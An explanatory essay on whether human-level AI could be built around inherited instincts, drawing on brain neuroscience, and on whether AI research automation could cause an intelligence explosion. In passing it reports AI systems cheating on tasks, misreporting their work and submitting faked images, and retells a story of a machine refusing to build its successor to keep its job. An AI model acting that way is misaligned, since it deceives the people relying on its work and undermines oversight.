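# Human-like AI with built-in instincts, and whether AI improving AI would lead to rapid capability growth

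## The two questions and the terms they need

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable human can do. Superhuman AI clearly exceeds the best humans, either in one field or in almost all of them. No fully general AI of either kind exists yet, but researchers have asked two questions about it since the first computers. The first is whether engineers could build a human-level machine around primitive instincts, as evolution seems to have done with animal brains. An instinct here is a behaviour or motivation that comes from an agent's design or genes and not from its experience. The second is whether, once machines can do AI research, each system would help to build a better one, so that capability grows very fast.

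*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) raises both questions. The statistician I. J. Good expected people to design the first such machine partly by analogy with the brain, give it a very large artificial neural network, and teach it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. Machines would then design all later machines, and Good declined to guess what principles those would follow. So an answer about instincts may fit the first human-level machines well but hardly apply to later ones.

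If a machine has wants, they also affect whether it builds a successor and what kind it builds. Good retells a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this was no great obstacle, since the machine could still improve itself bit by bit with new equipment.

### How present AI systems learn

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Training sets these strengths. A computer compares the network's output with a target, adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions, write programs and carry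 out long tasks on a computer.

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Turing (1950) described the principle and tried it on a simple machine, with little success by his own account. He noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of them, so he wanted a second, "unemotional" channel for instructions in some language. Language models have something like this channel, since they take most of their knowledge from text before reinforcement learning shapes how they use it.

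Turing wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education and its other experience, and he proposed building a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child brain held "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Anyone who wants to build a machine around instincts expects that hope to be wrong, because they think the inherited part contributes a great deal to the adult mind. A reward function is one place where a designer can build in instincts, because it sets, before any learning starts, which outcomes count as good.

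The remaining term is computing power, or "compute", which is the number of arithmetic operations a stock of chips can perform in a given time. AI companies divide it between training new models, running finished ones and testing research ideas. Running finished models matters most for the second question because software is easy to copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI has reached expert level in AI research and that such systems need about as much compute to run as today's.

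### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument then takes a few lines. Set out in steps, with the premise he left unstated in its place, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
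3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than humans can, including machines better than itself.
4. *Unstated:* each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
5. So improvement follows improvement in an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

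Step 3 has a small gap because Good compares the machine with any one person, but it takes a whole community to design a computer. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes two separate milestones. The first is a machine with roughly one human's problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science, and the second is a group of machines that together match the whole computer science community. Solomonoff allowed about ten years between them for building ten thousand duplicates, so copying closes the gap but takes time and hardware.

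Step 4 is much harder to establish. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, but the total gain never reaches 20. Or suppose each redesign adds a full 10 points but takes twice as long as the one before. Steps 1 to 3 hold in both cases, but there is no intelligence explosion. Good remarked that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That would make the first step past human level cheap, but we couldn't infer from it how hard later steps would be.

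The philosopher David Chalmers gave the missing premise a name, the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes it and recasts the issue as one of returns on investment. An AI invests its mental work in better AI; how much further mental work does it get back? He starts from a nuclear reactor, where the key number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. (Yudkowsky says outright that he intends no argument by analogy. The reactor is just a simple process to begin with.)

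He then sketches three cases. In the "fizzle", the easy discoveries run out and each further gain takes exponentially more computing, so even millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one would. In the "combustion", growth stays roughly exponential, as the world economy's has for decades, and AI gradually raises the rate. In the "explosion", AI uses its discoveries to give itself a larger, faster and better-organised brain, which no human inventor could do. Yudkowsky, who defends the explosive case, notes that the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He calls this version of the point "incredibly oversimplified", and it is at best indirect evidence, because natural selection and engineering may face quite different difficulties.

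The dispute has remained roughly the same. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who expect recursive improvement to lead to an explosion, and the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who think diminishing returns or more basic constraints would prevent one. Someone can accept everything Good wrote about machines designing machines and still agree with Chollet.

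The history can be told through five people. Turing was already using the reactor analogy in 1950. He suggested that most human minds produce on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, while a few go "supercritical" and produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could do the same. Good supplied the argument about design in 1965 and thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. Solomonoff added the first dated milestones and a growth model in which the capacity of a partly artificial research community goes to infinity within a few years or decades, depending on spending. He warned that such an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, popularised the word "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human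 intelligence and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky turned the argument into an open problem in economics, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites a 2001 work by Yudkowsky for the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

### Three claims that people run together

The terminology has become less consistent since then. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) charted the terms by publication and found that most appear only once. Three terms are worth defining here.

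Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The paper rejects the reading that "self" misleadingly suggests, in which one program rewrites its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" in a purely structural sense, and treats *fully autonomous* self-improvement as the case most likely to be explosive.

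An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is more modest than Good's because it specifies a pace but not an end point. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for an explosion that comes from better software alone. It is not sufficient, because the acceleration could be very gradual.

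With those terms in hand, it is easier to keep apart three claims that often travel together:

- AI contributes to AI research.
- AI does all of AI research.
- AI progress accelerates without limit.

Even a large contribution need not produce lasting acceleration. If writing code takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes coding instantaneous, the project finishes in half the time. That gain happens only once, and any further speedup has to come from shortening the other half. Older technologies have had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Fast growth also differs from accelerating growth. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of its researchers observe that capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and say they study recursive self-improvement to learn whether to expect an acceleration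 on top of that.

Full automation would replace the human researchers, but research problems would still tend to get harder as the easy ideas are used up. Experiments would still need chips, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the system that planned it. The outcome then depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Economists summarise that balance in a number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop speeds up; at exactly 1 it keeps a steady pace, and below 1 it slows down. Full automation alone doesn't determine which of these we would get. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a few good rounds wouldn't settle the question either, because a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

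No physical process can literally grow "without limit". Some mathematical models do reach infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth, but Ord shows that this is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, the time for one full round of the improvement loop, to fall rapidly towards zero. He also identifies a class of growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

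Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much generation time matters. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late and slowed each round. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster, with the same multiplication per round.

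An intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth, although critics sometimes treat its impossibility as a refutation of the idea. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits. A loop that made five years of progress in six months and then stalled would still meet their definition of an intelligence explosion, and people would have to deal with the effects.

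### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI already contributes to AI research. It writes most of the code at the companies that build it. The best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023, and they have outperformed the experts on some research problems.

AI does not yet do all of the work. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and that people still have to step in. In OpenAI's tests, published in September 2026, its GPT-6 model failed some research-debugging problems that experienced staff can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

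## Why machines could reach human level and go past it

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, so it depends on people being able to build one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a three-premise argument that they could. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

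1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than most people who write about an intelligence explosion. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Amplification repeats Good's argument and depends on the proportionality thesis. Equivalence and extension are separate claims, and someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can still accept both.

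### Imitating the brain

Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. One starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Anything that behaves roughly as a human does is at least human-level, so Chalmers concludes that there will be human-level AI.

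Several philosophers and scientists reject some step of this argument. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that the human mind can do things no computer can, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that it does not work by following rules. Chalmers replies that engineers need not use an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on certain quantum processes, and if it does, engineers could build a device that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation could act like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. That is the right measure here, since a machine that designs better chips speeds up chip design whether or not it understands anything. He can't fully dismiss the objection that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that nobody could reproduce it, but he sees little evidence for this.

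The emulation argument shows at most that human-level machines are possible. It gives little idea of how hard they are to build, and the leading AI systems are not brain emulations.

### Repeating what evolution did

Chalmers's other argument does concern difficulty. Evolution produced human intelligence, including instincts, without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

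*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a serious gap in this argument. Imagine two universes. In one, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In both universes, anyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't tell from our existence which universe we are in. If we are in the second, evolution's success gives engineers little reason for optimism, because it may have needed a vast number of failed planets.

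How much to conclude from this depends on an unsettled dispute about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers of some kind, such as intelligent beings. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding it yourself is no evidence about whether that was easy or hard. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are many observers. This multiplies the odds of the easy universe over the hard one by 10^1000, a factor that almost no discovery in biology could outweigh. The assumption also commits you to certainty that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave the idea any chance above zero to begin with. It would be unwise to rest the case for human-level AI on self-indication, and more useful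 to ask what evidence survives if we assume only self-sampling.

Shulman and Bostrom's best answer is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Every step in our own ancestry had to happen at least once or we would not be here, but our existence did not require the same abilities to appear in other branches, and some did anyway. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories, signal to one another visually and use tools. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook and pulled a bucket of food out of a tube, with no prior training. Such abilities would be very unlikely to evolve several times on one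 planet if getting from a simple nervous system to flexible learning took astronomical luck.

This evidence has limits. An octopus's brain may work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can't be enlarged into a scientist. Nervous systems appeared only once, so their origin could have been the lucky step. And no other living species has reached human level, so the evidence doesn't show how likely that final step is, though the first species to get there may have crowded out the rest.

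For the last stretch, Shulman and Bostrom look at timing, using an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose many people each have one hour to pick five locks, and you hear only from those who succeed. They spend about the same time on each very hard lock, however hard it is, and have about that much time left at the end. Earth has perhaps a billion habitable years left after roughly four and a half billion. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced it would have done so this early, so there were probably fewer than eight. The same model implies that at most one of these steps came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that intelligence is rare because we arrived fairly late in Earth's habitable life, and the model does count against *very* easy evolution. But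 a few hard steps, mostly ancient ones, are a much smaller problem for engineers than hundreds of recent ones.

Even so, rerunning evolution on a computer may take too much computation to be a practical way to build AI. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16, and another century of chip progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Shortcuts might cut the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell which.

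So the evolutionary argument moderately supports the idea that engineers could build human-level intelligence. It mattered more in 2012 than it does today, because we can now look directly at what machines do.

### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers argues that engineers who reach human-level AI will soon go past it if they used an *extendible* method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Humans already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but he points out that this method isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children smarter. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulated brains might still help indirectly, because researchers could run them faster or experiment on their structure.

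By contrast, machine learning, the method that produced today's AI, looks extendible. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, while the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Neither source of progress depends on the level of human ability, so developers can keep adding computing power and making training more efficient after a system matches a human.

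Human intelligence may be below the limit of what is physically possible. The technology writer Kevin Kelly questioned this in 2017, asking what evidence anyone has that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Chalmers had already said it would be surprising if evolution had just recently reached an upper bound. Shulman and Bostrom's account of natural selection gives a more specific reason to doubt that it has. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and selection favours it only while the benefits outweigh those disadvantages. So human intelligence may have stopped increasing when the benefits of extra thinking on the savannah no longer outweighed them, short of the physical limit. A data centre is not held to the same energy budget, because it can draw as much power as its owner will pay for.

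### Speed, memory, shared learning and copying

Even a machine that reasoned no better than a person would differ from one in useful ways. Chalmers is careful to count speed separately from intelligence, but for getting work done the two can be hard to tell apart. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines an emulated brain running a million times faster than a biological one. Each second would then hold about eleven and a half days of thought. (The FAQ gives 31 years, which is the figure for a speedup of a *billion*.)

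Real systems are nowhere near that factor, but buyers can already pay for speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the mathematician John Cook (2026) estimated that people would need 132,800 working hours to translate one 166-page proof from OpenAI into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours, which is smaller by a factor of nearly 8,000. Cook's figure is a rough guess, and the comparison is between hours of labour and hours on the clock, so part of the gap may come from many copies working at once.

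Memory and learning differ too. A language model can take in several books within seconds. If one copy learns something from experience, its developer can use the record to train all the others, and identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments to their connections. People have to squeeze what they know into speech or writing, and their students have to unpack it again. (The AI researcher Neil Lawrence suspects this has an upside: because humans communicate so slowly, they have to form deep, compact ideas about the world, and machines may feel less need to.)

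Copying probably matters most. The arithmetic is simple enough to do with round numbers, which are illustrative and don't describe any particular company:

- A company owns one million chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and in practice the company gets 30% of that, so the total is 3 × 10^20.
- Its model uses 10^12 connections to produce each word or piece of a word, at two operations per connection. That makes 2 × 10^12 operations.
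- One running copy, or instance, produces 50 such pieces per second, far faster than anyone types. It therefore needs 10^14 operations per second.
- Dividing the total by that need gives three million instances.

If the company keeps two thirds of its chips for training and experiments, one million instances remain. Running 168 hours a week, they work as many hours as about four million full-time employees. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year. At that rate the same chips could run three million equally capable instances a year later, unless the company chose to run a larger model instead.

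Hours are a poor measure of output, though. A million copies of one model share its blind spots, and somebody has to decide what they should all do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That ratio is far below what the chips in the example above could support. The researchers identify human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

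### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly thinks the basic mistake in the argument so far is to treat intelligence as a quantity, like height, that a machine can have more or less of. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns. Human intelligence, in his view, is also a specialised bundle of abilities, which evolved to keep our species alive. He adds that, as in engineering, every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each particular thing. If Kelly is right, "smarter than humans" would have no meaning. François Chollet has similarly argued that intelligence is always specialised for certain problems and surroundings.

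Kelly is right that intelligence doesn't fall on a single line, but Chalmers had already shown that the argument works without one. It depends on there being some ability, G, where a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G still. Skill at programming or AI research could be such an ability. The argument also depends on the other abilities we care about rising when G rises far enough. How closely they follow G is a factual question, and Chalmers thought it would vary, with science perhaps rising more readily than wisdom or happiness.

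The trade-off argument is weaker than it looks. A specialist beats a generalist of the same size and cost, but a company can make the generalist larger or have it write and run a specialist program when it needs one. Kelly also wrote that no one machine can beat an average human at everything he or she does. This is still true in 2026, but this year's results show how much a machine can do without meeting that standard.

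On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to Alpöge, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). In September, OpenAI had used AI to settle a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about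 whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

These proofs are evidence that a language model can surpass the people whose writing it was trained on, because nobody had written the proofs down for a model to copy.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on more ordinary work, using 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July, against 8.3% for the next best model. Anthropic released an improved version, Fable 5.2, in November, so the best score is probably higher now.

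So four months before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the best Claude model on this index failed more than four in five freelance jobs. How hard the work is to check is a better clue to which ones it failed than how long they take, since the projects that take people longest on this index are not reliably the hardest for AI. When the index's makers tried using AI as the judge, it overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. To judge a 3D model properly, someone has to open it in professional software and inspect it as a client would, and AI agents were still bad at that. In one case GPT-5.5 had handed in faked images of an object, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the file. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

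AI models also fall short at office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### What "exceeding human level" can mean

With results this uneven, a machine reaches human level at different times for different abilities. It is already superhuman at some kinds of mathematics and below a competent freelancer at much design work. General human-level AI arrives only when the weakest of the important abilities catches up. By then most of the others will be far ahead, so there may never be a time when machines are simply our equals. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom already thought a machine that merely matched humans across the board was unlikely, except perhaps through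 close emulation of a brain, because software was already superhuman in many fields.

*From AGI to ASI* reserves the term "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. The system must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard is much higher than beating the best individual, which makes sense for a system that can run as a million copies.

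A feedback loop in AI research, however, depends on the skills that AI research requires rather than on either general threshold. A system could be hopeless at video animation and still design a better successor. But if it were seriously weak in any of the required skills, including judging which ideas are worth testing, the research would still need people, however well the system did at the rest.

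## How instincts work in animal brains

The human brain is the only known system with general human-level intelligence, and it combines instincts with a great capacity to learn. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the two fit together. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, offers one detailed proposal in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026). He divides the brain into two parts according to whether they do anything useful before learning.

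The *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex (the outer layer, which handles perception, language and planning), the striatum (a deeper region that helps choose actions) and the cerebellum (at the back, best known for coordinating movement). In Byrnes's view, the output of these parts is no more useful to the animal at birth than random output would be. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. It works from birth, contains fixed reactions, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.

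Genes still determine the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring plan and how fast each region learns, much as an engineer chooses the design of a neural network before training sets the connection strengths. The steering subsystem can also change somewhat with experience. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive, because a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens with each win. This amounts to a simple tally of wins, which is very different from learning a language.

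Some fixed reactions need no learning. In mice, one brainstem circuit detects incoming birds by the dark shape expanding overhead and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. A mouse that had to learn this by trial and error might be killed the first time a bird attacked. The example suggests why mammals process vision twice, once in the cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. The cortex may come to represent birds very well, but which neurons represent them depends on the animal's experience, so genes can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit in advance.

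### From hunger to a learned habit

When the body runs low on energy, certain neurons in the hypothalamus become active. Fixed circuits then produce the feeling of hunger, reduce fertility and sensitivity to pain, and make food more rewarding. Suppose a hungry toddler opens a kitchen cupboard, finds a biscuit and eats it. Taste signals reach the brainstem, where inherited circuitry responds to sweet, energy-rich food, and the steering subsystem issues a reward. The learning subsystem strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before the reward. After a few such finds, the thought of the cupboard attracts the child, who can now plan how to reach it, even though the child's genes contain no information about cupboards.

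To get from the taste of the biscuit to the thought of the cupboard, Byrnes relies on what he calls a *short-term predictor*. This is a small learning circuit that handles three kinds of signal:

- The *supervisor* comes from the steering subsystem and reports that something has happened, such as a sweet taste.
- The *context* is activity from anywhere else in the brain that might help to predict it.
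- The *output* is a guess that the supervisor signal is about to arrive.

In the simplest version, the circuit strengthens its connections from context signals that tend to occur about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor. When a prediction is wrong, the error adjusts the connections. The steering subsystem can then react to the prediction as if the event had already happened, so the child's mouth waters before the biscuit arrives. The prediction can also serve as a teaching signal for still earlier cues, so predictions can eventually come several minutes before the event.

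Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for signals as different as goosebumps, tears and the overall value of a plan. Having many of them lets an animal change its behavior when its needs change. Suppose a rat has learned to avoid a very salty drink and then becomes short of salt. Its predictor of overall value still predicts that the drink will be bad, but another predicts a salty taste. The steering subsystem, which also monitors the salt shortage, can override the first prediction, so the rat may seek out the drink even though it has never enjoyed it.

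### How a fixed circuit can respond to a friend's distress

Hunger is a fairly easy case because the brainstem receives taste signals directly. When a friend loses her job, you learn it from words because no sense organ can detect it, and your cortex represents the news in a pattern of activity that genes could not have specified. Yet the news hurts, and Byrnes thinks the hurt comes partly from an inherited drive. An essay in Asterisk magazine gives a similar example, in which a researcher feels ashamed of a mistake he made in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem has no representation of "scientist" or "status", but something in it has to produce the bad feeling. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem.

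A predictor alone can explain a fear of spiders. The brainstem detects something skittering, the body tenses, and a predictor learns to associate that reaction with the sight of webs and the word "spider". But if a predictor learned about your friend in the same way, it would pick up how *you* usually feel around her, which is probably good. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes a way round this:

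1. Inherited detectors in the brainstem respond to human faces, voices and movements. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "another person". A predictor trained on this signal can later switch it on when you only think of someone.
2. A second predictor learns from your own life which feelings, as the cortex represents them, go with displeasure. It learns only while you are paying attention to your own body.
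3. When the "another person" signal comes on, it briefly draws attention away from your own body. For a fraction of a second, any feelings active in the cortex are ones you associate with your friend.
4. The second predictor responds to these feelings as it would to yours and signals displeasure. The steering subsystem now has both signals at once, and together they indicate that somebody else is unhappy.
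5. Another signal, which registers the person as friend or enemy, determines the response. A friend's displeasure feels bad, and an enemy's feels good.

The fixed circuit therefore needs no representation of jobs or friendship, because everything reaches it as a prediction of a signal it already uses. Social instincts should then respond to what other people seem to feel, but not directly to what they see or believe, an implication we can compare with experience. Byrnes also uses this circuit to explain the wish to be liked. The circuit responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact or calls your name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you.

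The evidence for these particular steps is thin, and Byrnes calls the social circuits speculative. He is much more confident about the detectors and predictors. In one experiment he cites, rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them, as we would expect from his circuit. But he acknowledges the simpler explanation that rats may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

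Songbirds better support the general idea that a reward can depend on something learned. As Asterisk describes, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward learning, respond to how closely each note matches the memorised one. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

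### What cells and wiring show

If the two subsystems do such different jobs, they should look different under a microscope. A general learning machine can be built from many copies of a few parts, but a system that produces hundreds of separate reactions probably needs many kinds of parts. Swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, and the circuit that controls them has to account for breathing to keep food out of the airway.

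Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes active in each cell. The atlases found thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions. Different areas of the cortex reuse largely the same types, although the neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000. Chen and Macosko find that the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons in the steering subsystem and only slowly in the learning subsystem. They suggest that human ancestors could double the size of their cortex in six million years because this only required more neurons of existing types.

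The pattern fits Byrnes's theory well, but not perfectly. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, belongs to the more varied group, even though Byrnes thinks one of its main functions is to take part in the cortex's learning. A more serious limit is that we can't infer how cells are wired from their types. Genes could in principle connect the same few types in a different and useful way in each area of the cortex.

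Stimulating the deep regions provides more direct evidence that they contain drives. In rodents, activating specific groups of cells there can produce thirst, itching, nausea or behaviour typical of an isolated animal. A few human patients have reported despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

In a fruit fly, researchers can test whether wiring is enough to produce an instinctive response. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons using a map of the connections in an adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. A signal from another neuron pushes the voltage up or down, by an amount that depends on how many connections the two share, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers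 used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it signals. They did not train the model, and they adjusted only one number, the strength shared by all the connections.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of cell in live flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the tube extend, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other 95. The model also identified the known circuit for cleaning the antennae, and it correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would fail to excite a key cell in that circuit despite connecting to it directly.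 Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% held. Excluding the experiment on 106 cell types, most of which were expected to do nothing, 84% held.

So wiring and transmitter types are enough to reproduce simple reflexes fairly well, but not a drive. The model has no hunger or other internal state, so it would extend its feeding tube for sugar every time, whereas a real fly does so when it is hungry. It also leaves out the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and some of its errors involved a neuron that seems to use them. Because the map came from an adult, we can't use the model to tell which connections the fly inherited and which, if any, it learned.

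### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits, and the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Identifying one synapse's target among 10 billion neurons takes about 33 bits, so listing every synapse's target would take 3.3 × 10^15 bits, about 550,000 times what the genome can hold.

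*A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome. It says the brain's wiring passes through a "genomic bottleneck", meaning that genes store it in compressed form, so most of the brain need not start out random. For example, a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size. This example doesn't show whether short rules can also produce a network that does something specific.

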